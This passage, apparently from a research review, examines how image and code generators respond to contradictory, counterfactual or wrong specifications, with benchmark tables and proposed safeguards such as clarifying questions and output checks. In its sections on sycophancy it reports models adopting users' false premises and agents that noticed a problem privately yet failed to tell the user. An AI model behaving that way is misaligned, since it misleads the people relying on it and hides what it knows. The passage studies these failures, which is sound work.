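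Two other tests indicate that much of the trouble with CF-World probably comes from applying a stated rule to a whole scene. In one, the models drew simple symbolic scenes under 33 rules, each in its ordinary form and in several altered versions, such as gravity pulling to the left. They averaged 0.38 under ordinary rules and 0.33 under altered ones, so most of these failures did not come from contradicting the prior. In the other, they drew pairs of things that rarely occur together and averaged 0.85, compared with 0.97 for common pairs, so they can usually draw combinations that are merely unusual.

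### Contradictions between associations

The butterfly prompt doesn't alter any law. In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, a paper for the CVPR computer-vision conference, Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues call its problem a contextual contradiction. Concept A contextually contradicts concept B if the model associates A with a third thing, C, that is incompatible with B. The model associates butterflies with flowers, and a flower doesn't fit inside a hive. By contrast, a prompt for a girl who smiles and frowns at the same time is a direct contradiction, so no picture could satisfy it.

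Their diagnosis begins with maps of the model's attention. In "a howling wolf", the word "howling" influenced the wolf's mouth and also a moon that the prompt didn't mention. In "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" influenced the area around the hand, but "writing" dominated, and the image showed her holding a pen. As with the attention results for over-realisation, these maps show a correlation and don't establish why the pen appeared.

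Their experiments with timing are stronger evidence because they change the prompt during generation. A diffusion model fixes the layout and large shapes in its first few steps and fills in details later. Given "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", FLUX produced a night scene with a moon in the early steps. When the researchers began with a dog and a bird and switched to the wolf and the bat later, the scene stayed at midday and the animals changed into the right ones. When they started with a rat, which doesn't fly, instead of a bird, they got a sitting wolf with bat wings.

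This is the basis of stage-aware prompting. A language model, GPT-4o, looks for a contradiction and writes up to three successive prompts, each suited to what the image model is deciding at that point. For "A lion is doing a handstand", with 50 steps in all, the sequence is:

1. In steps 1–4, the prompt is "A man is doing a handstand in the park". The model has seen people do handstands, so it lays out an upside-down body.
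2. In steps 5–6, it becomes "A man in a lion costume is doing a handstand in the park", which brings in a lion's appearance without disturbing the pose.
3. From step 7 onwards, it is "A lion is doing a handstand in the park". The pose is now too far along to revert to a lion on four legs, but the model can still change the body's identity and details.

GPT-4o also rated how well the finished images matched their prompts, on a scale from 20 to 100. Whoops! is an existing set of 500 prompts that defy common sense. Whoops-Hard contains 100 difficult prompts from that set, and ContraBench contains 40 new prompts.

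| Prompt set | FLUX | FLUX, staged | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion 3, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoops! | 78.9 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| Whoops-Hard | 44.3 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
| ContraBench | 57.2 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 65.3 |

The 18-point gain for FLUX on Whoops-Hard may overstate the method's benefit. FLUX does much worse than Stable Diffusion 3 on that set but about as well on ContraBench. This could be because the researchers picked prompts on which FLUX happened to fail, some of which would have improved on a second attempt anyway. The gains of 8 to 9 points elsewhere on the harder sets seem more representative. GPT-4o both wrote the prompts and judged the results, but people agreed with its judgments. In a study with 61 participants, they found the staged image more accurate than the ordinary FLUX image in 81% of comparisons.

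The timing of the prompt switches matters, but only roughly. On Whoops-Hard, moving the switches by one step made almost no difference, while moving them by up to two steps lowered the score from 62.1 to 58.5. For a camping tent inside a bedroom, using the full prompt from the start failed to resolve the contradiction. Introducing it only at step 14, after a "pillow fort" prompt, changed fine details but was too late to produce a tent.

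The supplement to *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* attributes 63.3% of the remaining failures to a badly chosen substitute, 33.3% to limits of the image model, and 3.3% to timing. For "A man is welding without a mask", a better substitute written by hand solved the problem. Nothing helped with a man jumping into an empty swimming pool or a compass marked north, south, south and west. Other failures included a glove with six fingers and an upside-down bouquet, which suggests that the method does little to correct numbers and orientations. Some of these cases may not be contextual contradictions, since "without a mask" also mentions a mask that should not appear.

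A model can also satisfy an unusual request but get another aspect of the image wrong. FLUX often drew fantastical scenes as cartoons, even when the prompt specified a photorealistic picture. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that two earlier methods drew the unusual attributes in "A horned pelican" and "A bearded apple" but badly distorted the shapes of the pelican and the apple.

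### Counterfactual images that researchers had to discard

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed counterfactual images for *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, which tests whether these models look at a picture or answer from general knowledge. A model doing the latter might say that a three-legged peacock has two legs. The researchers had Gemini edit ordinary pictures, and two people then labelled each edited image without knowing what it was meant to show. The researchers kept an image only if both people chose the intended answer and found the quality acceptable.

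| What the edit had to change | Candidates | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 192 | 63.6% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 128 | 61.5% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 78 | 49.4% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 15 | 11.1% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 13 | 9.8% |
| All | 936 | 426 | 45.5% |

Wang and colleagues say that these rates are consistent with image models favouring familiar configurations, but that images were also rejected for being ambiguous or of poor quality. An animal with five legs might have been rejected because one leg was hard to make out, for instance. They give no rejection rate for ordinary pictures, so it isn't clear how many edits would have failed without any conflict with the prior. The differences between the rows are more informative, and indicate that a strong association isn't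 enough by itself to make a request fail. Nearly all tigers are orange and nearly all stop signs are octagons, yet Gemini could usually change an animal's colour or a sign's shape.

The peacock example is also a reason to doubt CF-World's scores. Its judges are vision-language models, which can report what is usual instead of what an image shows. When Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a smaller relative of one of the judges, on the positions of objects, its accuracy was 83.2% for ordinary arrangements and 41.2% for unusual ones. CF-World's judges were given more specific questions, and they agreed reasonably well with people (a weighted kappa of 0.58 to 0.70 on the counterfactual prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement). Still, CF-World's scores are better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often a model succeeds.

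### When the named feature wins

CF-World tested the effect of association strength directly by comparing common and rare pairs, and models did worse on the rare ones. *DOS* (2025) links failures to draw two objects together to how rarely captions mention both. However, no study here varied the strength of one association while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. It is therefore an inference that failure becomes steadily more likely as an association gets stronger, and some evidence complicates it.

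In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured what models draw by default separately from what they can draw on request. In one model with known training data, the variety of the training images correlated at 0.85 with the variety of the default images, so defaults seem to come from the data. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew refrigerators in few colours when the prompt named none, but drew other colours well when asked. Larger models had less varied defaults than smaller ones but followed explicit requests better, so a strong default does not necessarily stop a model from following a clear instruction.

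CF-World also found that stating the outcome in the prompt helped all 14 generators. The reason is less certain, because an implicit prompt requires the model to deduce the outcome as well as draw it. An image of a person wading normally could mean that the model followed its prior instead of the prompt, or that it failed to infer what surface tension would do.

The number of unusual objects in a prompt may matter too. In *Replace in Translation*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) built scenes by replacing ordinary objects with unlikely ones step by step. The images contained 91% of the required objects when the prompt had two and 45% when it had five. Five objects that normally go together might also have been difficult to generate, so this doesn't isolate the effect of what the models had learned about the world.

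The experiments that switched prompts midway tested how early a model fixes the relevant feature. In FLUX, a feature named in the prompt is unlikely to appear if it depends on the layout and the layout has already formed. Kang and Zwicker likewise found that steering a video model away from the ordinary version of a scene disrupted the scene if the steering began at the first step. They therefore left the earliest steps unsteered and steered most strongly later. This still produced snow and a night sky, so the early steps don't determine every feature. Something similar may happen outside diffusion models, for example when the opening lines of a program already fix part of a design, but this is an inference.

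An apparent conflict remains with over-realisation, where generators drew things that the user had ruled out. A likely explanation, which nobody has tested, is that generators add things more easily than they replace them. A horse can stand in a bathroom without displacing the sinks, but a dart has to replace the pen, and a hive has to replace the flower. If so, a false specification should have more effect when it adds a feature, such as a hole in the cover plate, than when it has to replace one that the rest of the input strongly suggests.

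## How following a wrong specification compares with failing to follow a correct one

When an image generator leaves out a hive the user asked for or adds a horse the user ruled out, the prompt is correct and the model fails to follow it. When a model turns a cover plate into a tall post, it is following an incorrect description exactly. Both give the user a bad result, but better instruction-following would fix only the first problem and might make the second worse.

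| Specification | Does the model follow it? | Example | Output matches the specification | Output matches the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | "Thin" gives a thin plate | Yes | Yes |
| Correct | No | "No horse" gives a horse | No | No |
| Wrong | Yes | "Tall" gives a tall part instead of a plate | Yes | No |
| Wrong | No | "Tall" still gives a thin plate | No | Yes, unless the output breaks down |

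Benchmarks of instruction-following compare the output with the prompt. This works when the prompt correctly describes the target. If the prompt specifies a tall part but the target is a thin plate, such a benchmark would give a tall part full marks and a thin plate none.

A model that ignores every description, true or false, could also produce a thin plate in the last row, so that result isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement.

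### How often models fail to follow correct prompts

In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) divided image generators' errors into 27 types, starting from users' complaints. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand for each type, and people judged the images from five open generators. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the types. SD stands for Stable Diffusion.

| Type of prompt | Flux | SD 3.5 Large | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3 Medium | SDXL |
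|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of particular objects | 93.3 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 40.0 |
| Spatial relations | 50.0 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| Negation | 25.0 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 46.4 |
| Reversal of a normal relation | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact numbers of objects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 27 types | 51.0 | 40.1 | 30.6 | 24.3 | 21.1 |

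These rates depend heavily on how difficult the prompts are, and Hayes and colleagues wrote theirs to provoke failures. One counting prompt asked for exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas. In a separate test, Flux succeeded 65.5% of the time with one object, 10.3% with two and 3.4% with three. The average success rate for rendering text fell from 52% for three tokens to 14% for ten and zero for fifty. A researcher could therefore get almost any failure rate above about half by choosing the length of the text.

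Combining requirements makes failure more likely, and possibly by more than the separate failure rates would suggest. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, survey work on negation, counting and spatial relations, and define an interference ratio for prompts that contain all three:

ρ = P(all three satisfied) / [P(count) · P(spatial) · P(negation)].

If a model satisfies each of three requirements 70% of the time and the failures are independent, it satisfies all three 34.3% of the time and ρ is 1. Vatsa and colleagues report that ρ is consistently below 1 in practice because satisfying one requirement interferes with another. For instance, a model may get the layout right but the number of objects wrong. Their example of a drop from 34.3% to about 20% uses assumed numbers, not measurements.

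The survey also gives some support to the idea that generators' training data rarely shows how "no" changes a caption. Explicit negation occurs in about 0.4% of captions in MS COCO, a widely used image dataset, and about 2.5% in the larger CC12M.

Newer generators still fail on hard prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collected 801 prompts meant to be as difficult as possible, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Under strict scoring, an image passes only if it meets every hard constraint. The pass rate was 23.9% for Google's Nano Banana Pro, 14.9% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 and 3.5% for the open model FLUX.2 dev. These figures may be slightly too high, since the evaluation leaves out images that its checking program can't measure, including some with unrecognisable text.

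Vatsa and colleagues attribute such failures to the architecture of image models and conclude that scaling the models up won't be enough. Hu and colleagues' results only partly support this. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9% to 33.0% with no change to the image model. On prompts that require a calculation, like the one about dice, the score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, so much of the difficulty was in working out what to draw. On spatial and 3D reasoning, it fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, which fits an architectural explanation better.

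### Why the two kinds of error can't be ranked

Even a single generator has no general failure rate to use in this comparison, because its score depends on the benchmark. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-Image-2 has a strict score of 74.6% on GenExam, a benchmark of drawing tasks from disciplines such as history and biology. It scored 10.2% on their own benchmark.

Scores differ just as much between benchmarks that test the same ability. GPT-Image-1 scored 75% for the positions of objects on GenEval, a benchmark of simple prompts, according to *Nucleus-Image* (2026). It scored 60.5% on the spatial questions in *Everything in Its Place* (2026) and 1.3% on the spatial tasks of *GenOlympiad*. The ranking of models can also change between benchmarks. SD 3.5 Large did better than FLUX.1 dev on GenEval's position prompts (34% against 22%), but FLUX did better on the spatial prompts of Hayes and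 colleagues. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) argues that GenEval no longer reliably measures what modern generators can do.

Failures to follow correct specifications are also hard to compare with the effects of wrong ones because studies can measure them differently. Flux failed on 75% of the negation prompts of Hayes and colleagues, while a wrong diagnosis lowered the pass rate of GPT-5.3 Codex by 11 percentage points compared with a correct one. The 64-point difference between these figures doesn't show that negation is the bigger problem. The 75% is a raw failure rate on prompts designed to cause failure, and includes images that might have gone wrong without the negation. The 11 points are a difference between two conditions on the same programs, which removes most of the failures that would have happened anyway.

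Neither figure reflects how often the situation arises. A rare kind of wrong specification that ruins every output can do less damage overall than a common kind of correct prompt that the model fails to follow one time in ten.

### The case that obedience increases exposure

A model can follow a wrong description only if it can follow descriptions. In the Bayes calculation, a false "tall" had the same effect as a true one with the same outline. So if the model has no other evidence, training it to respond more reliably to "tall" must also strengthen the effect of a false one.

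Suppose that every part is either thin or tall, that 5% of descriptions are wrong, and that the model follows its description with probability f whether or not it is true. The part then comes out as intended with probability

0.95f + 0.05(1 − f).

Raising f from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the share of parts the model gets right from 59% to 86%. But the share it gets wrong by following a false description also rises, from 3% to 4.5%. These mistakes grow from 7% to 32% of all errors, largely because the model makes fewer errors of other kinds.

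An experiment on AI agents supports the causal part of this argument by showing that wrong advice does more harm when agents are told to follow it. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a wrong suggestion from the user to tasks from six benchmarks, such as a confident guess that a bug is in a file where it isn't. The tasks were otherwise unchanged and still solvable. On a benchmark of real software bugs, the five agents solved 77.2% to 90.0% of the tasks with no added suggestion and 64.0% to 75.5% with a wrong one. When agents were also instructed to always follow the suggestion, they solved 50.2% to 60.6%.

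*Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) found that larger models in one family were more likely to obey an instruction that didn't belong in their source text, and that the smallest model avoided doing so mainly because it couldn't carry out the instruction.

### Better models are not always more exposed

The pattern across models is less favourable to the argument. Averaged over the six benchmarks of Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score without wrong suggestions (73.9) and lost the least with them (8.5 points), while Gemini 3.1 Pro started at 68.9 and lost 17.6 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that more capable agents had larger relative drops, but in these averages they tended to have smaller ones. The trend isn't consistent, because GPT 5.5 had the second-best original score (71.1) but lost more (14.7 points) than Gemini 3.7 Flash, which started at 69.8 and lost 10.0.

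The counts that Jaiswal and colleagues published for correct and wrong diagnoses of the same faulty programs give the following pass rates.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3% | 85.3% | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1% | 60.0% | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 65.6% | 24.3 |
| GLM-5 | 86.6% | 56.1% | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8% | 58.2% | 15.6 |

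GPT-5.3 Codex did best with correct diagnoses and lost the least with wrong ones, the opposite of what we would expect if following diagnoses more closely simply made a model more vulnerable to wrong ones. Among the other four models, however, Qwen3-Coder did worst with correct diagnoses and lost the least with wrong ones. One possible explanation is that a weak model makes little use of any diagnosis, a stronger one carries out whatever it receives, and the strongest can often find the bug by itself. Five models are too few to establish this pattern, and Codex also ran with low reasoning effort while the others ran with none.

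Both comparisons mix two abilities, because a model can pass by following good advice or by solving the problem alone. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, come closer to separating them. They tested 56 open models, including versions from before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to do what users ask. Each model chose between a true and a false answer, first neutrally and then with text that endorsed the false one. The researchers measured:

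- **the margin**, which is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the true answer in the neutral version;
- **the push**, which is how far the endorsement lowers those log odds.

A user's endorsement of a false answer makes the model switch to it only if the endorsement multiplies the odds of that answer by more than the model's initial odds in favour of the true one. If the model favours the true answer by 9 to 1, it will still give that answer after an endorsement that multiplies the odds of the false one by 5, but not after one that multiplies them by 20. A model could therefore become more responsive to what users tell it and still make fewer errors, provided that its initial odds in favour of the truth grow faster than the effect of an endorsement.

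Instruction tuning made some small models less robust, but it usually made large ones more robust, mainly by widening the margin. Training a model to follow instructions therefore doesn't always make it more vulnerable to wrong ones. But the tests used questions of fact, selected so that the model already favoured the true answer. A model couldn't have learned the intended depth of a cover plate in advance, so for wrong specifications of that kind the margin may be small or even negative, however large the model is.

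Other results suggest that training matters at least as much as general ability. In *PARROT* (2025), GPT-4 followed false claims 80.3% of the time and its successor GPT-4.1 only 10.2%. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that resistance to wrong suggestions was only weakly correlated with performance on prompts that contained no suggestion.

### Could a capable model check its specification?

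The main reply to the exposure argument is that f can differ between true and false specifications. A capable model could compare the specification with its other information, follow it when the two agree, and flag the conflict when they don't.

On problems they can check, some models already come close to using correct information without being equally vulnerable to false information. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether language models understand the rules for which versions of a software library a project accepts. On 61 hard items, a tentative correct hint ("I think the answer is...") raised Claude Sonnet's accuracy from 67% to 97%, while a tentative false hint typically changed no more than two answers for any model. However, De Marez and colleagues found that false claims mislead models more often when the user sounds sure, with the rate of switched answers rising from 17% to 47%. *Prompt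 Design at Scale* (2026) also found that five models agreed with a false premise at most 8.3% of the time in any test condition.

A model may be able to check a specification and still not do so. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), models that had let a false assumption pass mostly identified it as false when asked directly (51% to 75%). *Pander Score* (2026) found that all 18 models tested were more likely to accept a doubtful claim when it was part of an instruction than when it came up in conversation. This deference is sometimes appropriate, for example when a user wants help defending one side of a debate. It is a failure when the user wants something true and the model adopts the false assumption without comment.

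Wu and colleagues found that when agents went along with a bad suggestion, they had usually accepted it as fact without evaluating it (54% to 89% of cases, depending on the model), and had seldom expressed doubt before complying (2% to 19%). In customer-service conversations, by contrast, the agents recognised the problem in their private reasoning 92% of the time on average, but three Gemini models then failed to tell the user in 23% to 34% of those cases. A model may therefore need to learn both to look for errors and to mention them.

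Training cannot supply missing evidence. The agents in *XYEval* still solved half or more of the software tasks when ordered to follow bad advice because they could read the code and run tests. A model that receives only an outline and the word "tall" can check the word only against how common tall parts are. It also cannot ask the engineer if the program returns only a finished part.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

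A fair test would give the same models the same unfinished parts under four conditions and measure the results the same way. For a plate that should be thin, the conditions would be as follows.

| Description | Status | What to compare with the absent condition |
|---|---|---|
| "Thin" | Correct | Increase in thin parts: benefit of a correct description |
| "Tall" | Wrong | Increase in tall parts: uptake. Decrease in thin parts: harm |
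| None | Absent | – |
| "Not tall" | Correct, but negated | Increase in tall parts: effect of mentioning the feature |

Comparing both a wrong description and a negated one with a no-description condition would put their effects on the same scale, so subtracting one from the other would make sense. The benchmark of Elfatairy and colleagues lacks a no-description condition. For models always trained with descriptions, the researchers would also need a separately trained unconditioned baseline.

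The scorer should measure the finished part without seeing the description. Hayes and colleagues found that vision-language models shown the original prompt were more likely to confirm that the image matched it. If the prompt is wrong, this bias would hide the error the experiment is meant to detect. An objection or a question from the generative model should count as a separate outcome, since it is neither a correct part nor a wrong one.

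To test whether better instruction following makes a model easier to mislead, the researchers would repeat the experiment at several stages of one model's instruction tuning, with two versions of each part. One version would contain only the outline, and the other would also include evidence against "tall", such as a line that passes 12 mm bolts through the plate. Uptake of "tall" should rise during training in both versions if following instructions better necessarily means being misled more, but only in the version without that evidence if models can learn to check.

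Jaiswal and colleagues' faulty programs would be a convenient place to start, because they already include conditions with a correct diagnosis, a wrong diagnosis and no diagnosis. They lack a condition that truthfully states where the bug is not.

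## How far a specification can be trusted, and what protects against errors in it

Correct descriptions improve a model's output and wrong ones make it worse, so whether they are worth using depends on how often they are wrong. Xiao's figures for programs in computer-aided design (CAD) give a rough idea of the error rate a user can tolerate.

### The break-even error rate

Xiao trained a small code model on programs that each began with a header, a short description of the part's features. He then gave the model the first 40% of each of 400 new programs to complete, with either the correct header or another program's. When the headers were in plain words, adherence was 0.523 with correct ones and 0.325 with wrong ones. Compared with the unconditioned baseline of 0.406, correct headers raised adherence by 0.117 and wrong ones lowered it by 0.081.

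If a share e of the headers is wrong, the average change from the baseline is

0.117 · (1 − e) − 0.081 · e.

This is zero when e = 0.117/0.198, or about 59%, so on Xiao's averages, text headers improve average adherence if fewer than that are wrong. Xiao doesn't make this calculation. If the engineer's search system returned the wrong record one time in twenty, average adherence would be 0.513, well above the baseline.

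Xiao also tested token headers, which use special symbols instead of words. They aren't worth using at any error rate, because even correct ones scored only 0.376. The score was low mainly because just 47.7% of the programs with correct token headers ran, compared with 60.3% for the baseline.

The table repeats the calculation for different ways of counting Xiao's results.

| Headers and programs | Change with a correct header | Change with a wrong header | Break-even error rate |
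|---|---|---|---|
| Text, all 400 programs | +0.117 | −0.081 | 59% |
| Text, first training run | +0.052 | −0.072 | 42% |
| Text, second training run | +0.185 | −0.056 | 77% |
| Text, third training run | +0.115 | −0.115 | 50% |
| Text, each distinct input counted once | +0.123 | −0.058 | 68% |
| Text, kinds of part weighted by how common they are | +0.105 | −0.086 | 55% |
| Text, parts that are only tall | +0.822 | −0.044 | 95% |
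| Text, parts that are only thin | −0.024 | −0.152 | never pays |
| Token, all 400 programs | −0.031 | −0.152 | never pays |
| Token, each distinct input counted once | +0.008 | −0.115 | 7% |

The 59% is imprecise, since three training runs that differed only in their random seed gave 42%, 77% and 50%. It also depends heavily on the kind of part. The baseline seldom produces a tall part, so a correct header helps a lot and a wrong one does little harm. The baseline already does well on thin parts such as the cover plate, where even a correct header doesn't help. On these figures, the engineer would be better off with the baseline for those parts, however accurate her descriptions were. But Xiao makes no claim about any single kind of part, and only 15 of the 400 programs were purely tall.

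The choice of measure can change the decision too. Xiao also scored the text of each program with the script that had produced the headers. By that measure, token headers would seem worth using until about 49% of them were wrong, largely because the script gives credit to programs that don't run.

### What the average hides

The calculation gives equal weight to a feature lost to a wrong header and a feature gained from a correct one. If a loss matters ten times as much as a gain, perhaps because somebody manufactures the part before noticing the error, the break-even rate for text headers falls from 59% to 13%.

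The user also doesn't know which parts the wrong headers have affected. In Xiao's test, 63.8% of the programs with wrong text headers ran, compared with 62.6% of those with correct ones. If 5% of the headers are wrong, about 5.1% of the programs that run have a wrong header, so discarding the programs that fail doesn't reduce the share with wrong headers.

### Checking the specification's format

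A format check can reject a misspelt feature or an empty field, and it does almost no harm when the specification is right. But it would have accepted all of Xiao's wrong headers, because they were genuine headers from other programs.

Comparing the header with the unfinished program is more promising, because a depth of 10 mm on a 100 mm outline contradicts "tall". But the first 40% of the program contained one of the intended features in only 17.8% of Xiao's programs, so such a check would often have little to compare with the header. Prompt rewriting has the same limit. It can delete an object that the user has ruled out, but the word "tall" alone does not show that it needs changing.

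### Asking before generating

A system can also question the user before it writes anything. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify Before You Draw*, built such a system for CAD, called ProCAD, from two fine-tuned copies of a small language model. It works as follows:

1. The clarifier reads the description and looks for dimensions that are missing, contradictory or geometrically impossible.
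2. If it finds none, it passes the description on unchanged. Otherwise it puts all its questions to the user in one message.
3. It rewrites the description using the answers.
4. The coder turns the corrected description into a program.

In one example, the description of a mounting plate gave the radius of its four holes as 8 in one sentence and 10 in another. The clarifier asked only which was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same role, also asked the user to confirm the holes' positions, which the description had already given.

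Yuan and colleagues built the test by having GPT-5-mini introduce flaws into correct descriptions. The test set had 1,000 clear descriptions, 1,065 with missing dimensions and 404 with conflicting dimensions. GPT-5-mini also played the user, answering questions based on the correct description. The table gives the mean Chamfer distance, which measures how far the generated part's surface lies from the correct part's surface, and the share of programs that didn't produce a valid part. Lower is better for both.

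| Clarifier | Coder | Mean Chamfer distance (thousandths) | Invalid programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.80 | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.10 | 4.8% |
| ProCAD | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.85 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ProCAD | 2.69 | 2.3% |
| ProCAD | ProCAD | 0.63 | 0.9% |

The first three rows show the effect of the questions most clearly, because they use the same coder. The benefit would probably be smaller for flawed descriptions in general, because Yuan and colleagues kept only those that made their coder's Chamfer distance at least ten times worse.

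The ProCAD paper doesn't give a separate score for conflicting descriptions, but its failure analysis gives a lower bound for those with a single conflict. The clarifier fully resolved 98.2% of the 741 descriptions with one flaw, leaving about 13 failures. Even if all 13 were conflicts, it must have resolved about 96% of the 314 descriptions with a single conflict. It fully resolved 77.1% of the descriptions with two flaws. Nearly all of its failures came from asking too few questions.

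Yuan and colleagues also ran a test based on 100 parts in which people wrote the unclear descriptions and answered the clarifier's questions. The trained clarifier averaged 0.79 out of 1 for resolving the problem, compared with 0.93 in the simulated test, although the simulated figure includes the 1,000 clear descriptions. The share of invalid programs rose from 0.9% to 12.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.70 as the clarifier in the same test.

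When a description is correct, ProCAD occasionally asks a needless question. A question about a clear description scored zero for efficiency, and ProCAD averaged 0.965 across all 2,469 descriptions, so at most 85 of the 1,000 clear descriptions can have prompted one. For descriptions with several flaws, the process took about 10 seconds with a simulated user, and a real person would take longer to answer. Forcing Claude to ask a second round of questions nearly tripled the time and raised the share of flaws resolved only from 80% to 81%.

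The clarifier's main limitation is that it looks for gaps and contradictions, and a false description may contain neither. If the engineer's search system returns "a tall post, 100 mm wide and 250 mm deep", the clarifier has nothing to ask about. An error in a vaguer description might be easier to catch. "A tall part, 100 mm wide" lacks a depth, so the clarifier would probably ask for one, and the engineer's answer of 10 mm would expose the mistake. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this case. They also assumed that the user answers every clear question correctly, so someone who knows the target must be available.

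### Giving the model a way to work without the specification

Deleting a doubtful header can reduce adherence, even if the header is wrong. Xiao's model had no training for missing headers, and its adherence in this masked condition was 0.243, compared with 0.325 for wrong headers. Without a header, 85.5% of its programs ran, more than in any other condition, but nearly three in five of those had none of the intended features.

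The proposed remedy is specification dropout, which hides the specification in some training examples, as developers do for classifier-free guidance. Xiao trained a version with a dropout rate of one half but never scored it on the finished solids, his main measure. It is therefore unknown whether it would match the unconditioned baseline when the header is missing, or how much performance it would lose when the header is correct. The gradual decline in *Use What You Know*, where training allowed "unknown" entries, is encouraging but comes from a very different task.

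Dropout also wouldn't train the model to ignore false headers. The headers left in training would all be true, so the model would presumably still follow a false "tall". A separate mechanism is needed to determine when to fall back. Tao and Agrawal's two-stream decoder is one candidate, but it runs the model twice for each token and requires a model that works reasonably well without the specification. Xiao suggests combining dropout with the two-stream decoder, but has tested neither under his main measure.

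Another option, based on the Bayes calculation, is to include wrong headers in training about as often as they occur in use. An ideal model would then learn how far to trust a header. In the earlier example with one wrong record in twenty, a false "tall" would produce a tall part 68% of the time instead of always, but a true "tall" would also produce one only 68% of the time.

Xiao's derangement control is an extreme case, in which the model was trained with every header attached to the wrong program. It then scored 0.343 with correct headers and 0.340 with wrong ones, both below the baseline. The training removed the harm from wrong headers, but also the benefit of correct ones. Noise-robust training doesn't protect against false labels at inference either. It recovers what a label means from unreliable training data, which would make the model follow a false label more faithfully.

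### Checking the output against its source

The reference used to check the output must be independent of the error in the specification. The finished post passes a check against the description "tall" but fails one against the engineer's drawing of a plate 10 mm deep. If a search system returned the wrong record, comparing the part with that record would not reveal the mistake.

Xiao's scoring shows how such a check can work. He ran each program, measured the resulting solid, and compared it with the features of the original design, regardless of which header the model had received. He could do this because the original program already existed. In practice, the source might be a drawing, a customer's order, the original photograph or the current code. If nobody recorded what was intended, the only source is the person who knows.

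The check also has to be accurate, or it will reject good parts. Xiao applied his check to the 400 original programs, which are correct by definition. Only 271 ran, and 61 of those (23%) lacked at least one feature that the script had read from their text. If 5% of the parts that run had wrong headers, only about one alarm in five would be genuine, even if the check caught every misled part.

Comparing exact dimensions should cause fewer false alarms than comparing labels such as "thin", and it can catch smaller errors. Yuan and colleagues argue that images and point clouds (sets of points on a part's surface) are often too coarse to enforce exact dimensions. A hole with a radius of 10 instead of 8 might look right in a picture, but the part wouldn't fit.

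### Whether people notice

Much of this checking falls to the people who use the output, and some evidence suggests that they do compare it with what they wanted. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) analysed 172 occasions on which novice software engineering students reported intervening, out of 962 turns with generative AI. In 74.4% of them the output didn't suit the task, for example because it was too generic or didn't match the intended scope, while only 16.9% involved something incorrect. This is mildly encouraging, because a model that follows a wrong specification often produces sound work that doesn't suit the task. But the students could report only the problems they noticed, so the figures don't show how many they missed.

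*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom said they checked AI output, for instance against other online resources. That could catch a false date, but the right thickness for the engineer's plate isn't on any website. People may also overstate their own checking.

People rely less on a system after seeing it fail. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 participants in which 10%, 30% or 50% of AI-generated diagrams contained errors. Participants who saw more errors used the system less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This response protects users only from errors they can see. When a description is wrong but the part is well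 made and matches it, users have no reason to become more cautious and may keep trusting the system as more wrong descriptions arrive.

The experiment closest to the cover plate example is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Cognitive forcing functions are interface features that make users stop and think before accepting a suggestion. The researchers planted errors in AI-written plans for writing tasks and kept each draft consistent with its plan. A reader who only compared the draft with the plan would therefore find nothing wrong, and would have to check the task itself to find the errors.

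An engineer who sees only the word "tall" and a tall part is in the same position. She would be more likely to notice the error if she saw the depth in millimetres beside her original drawing, but checking it would take time on every part, including the great majority whose descriptions were right.
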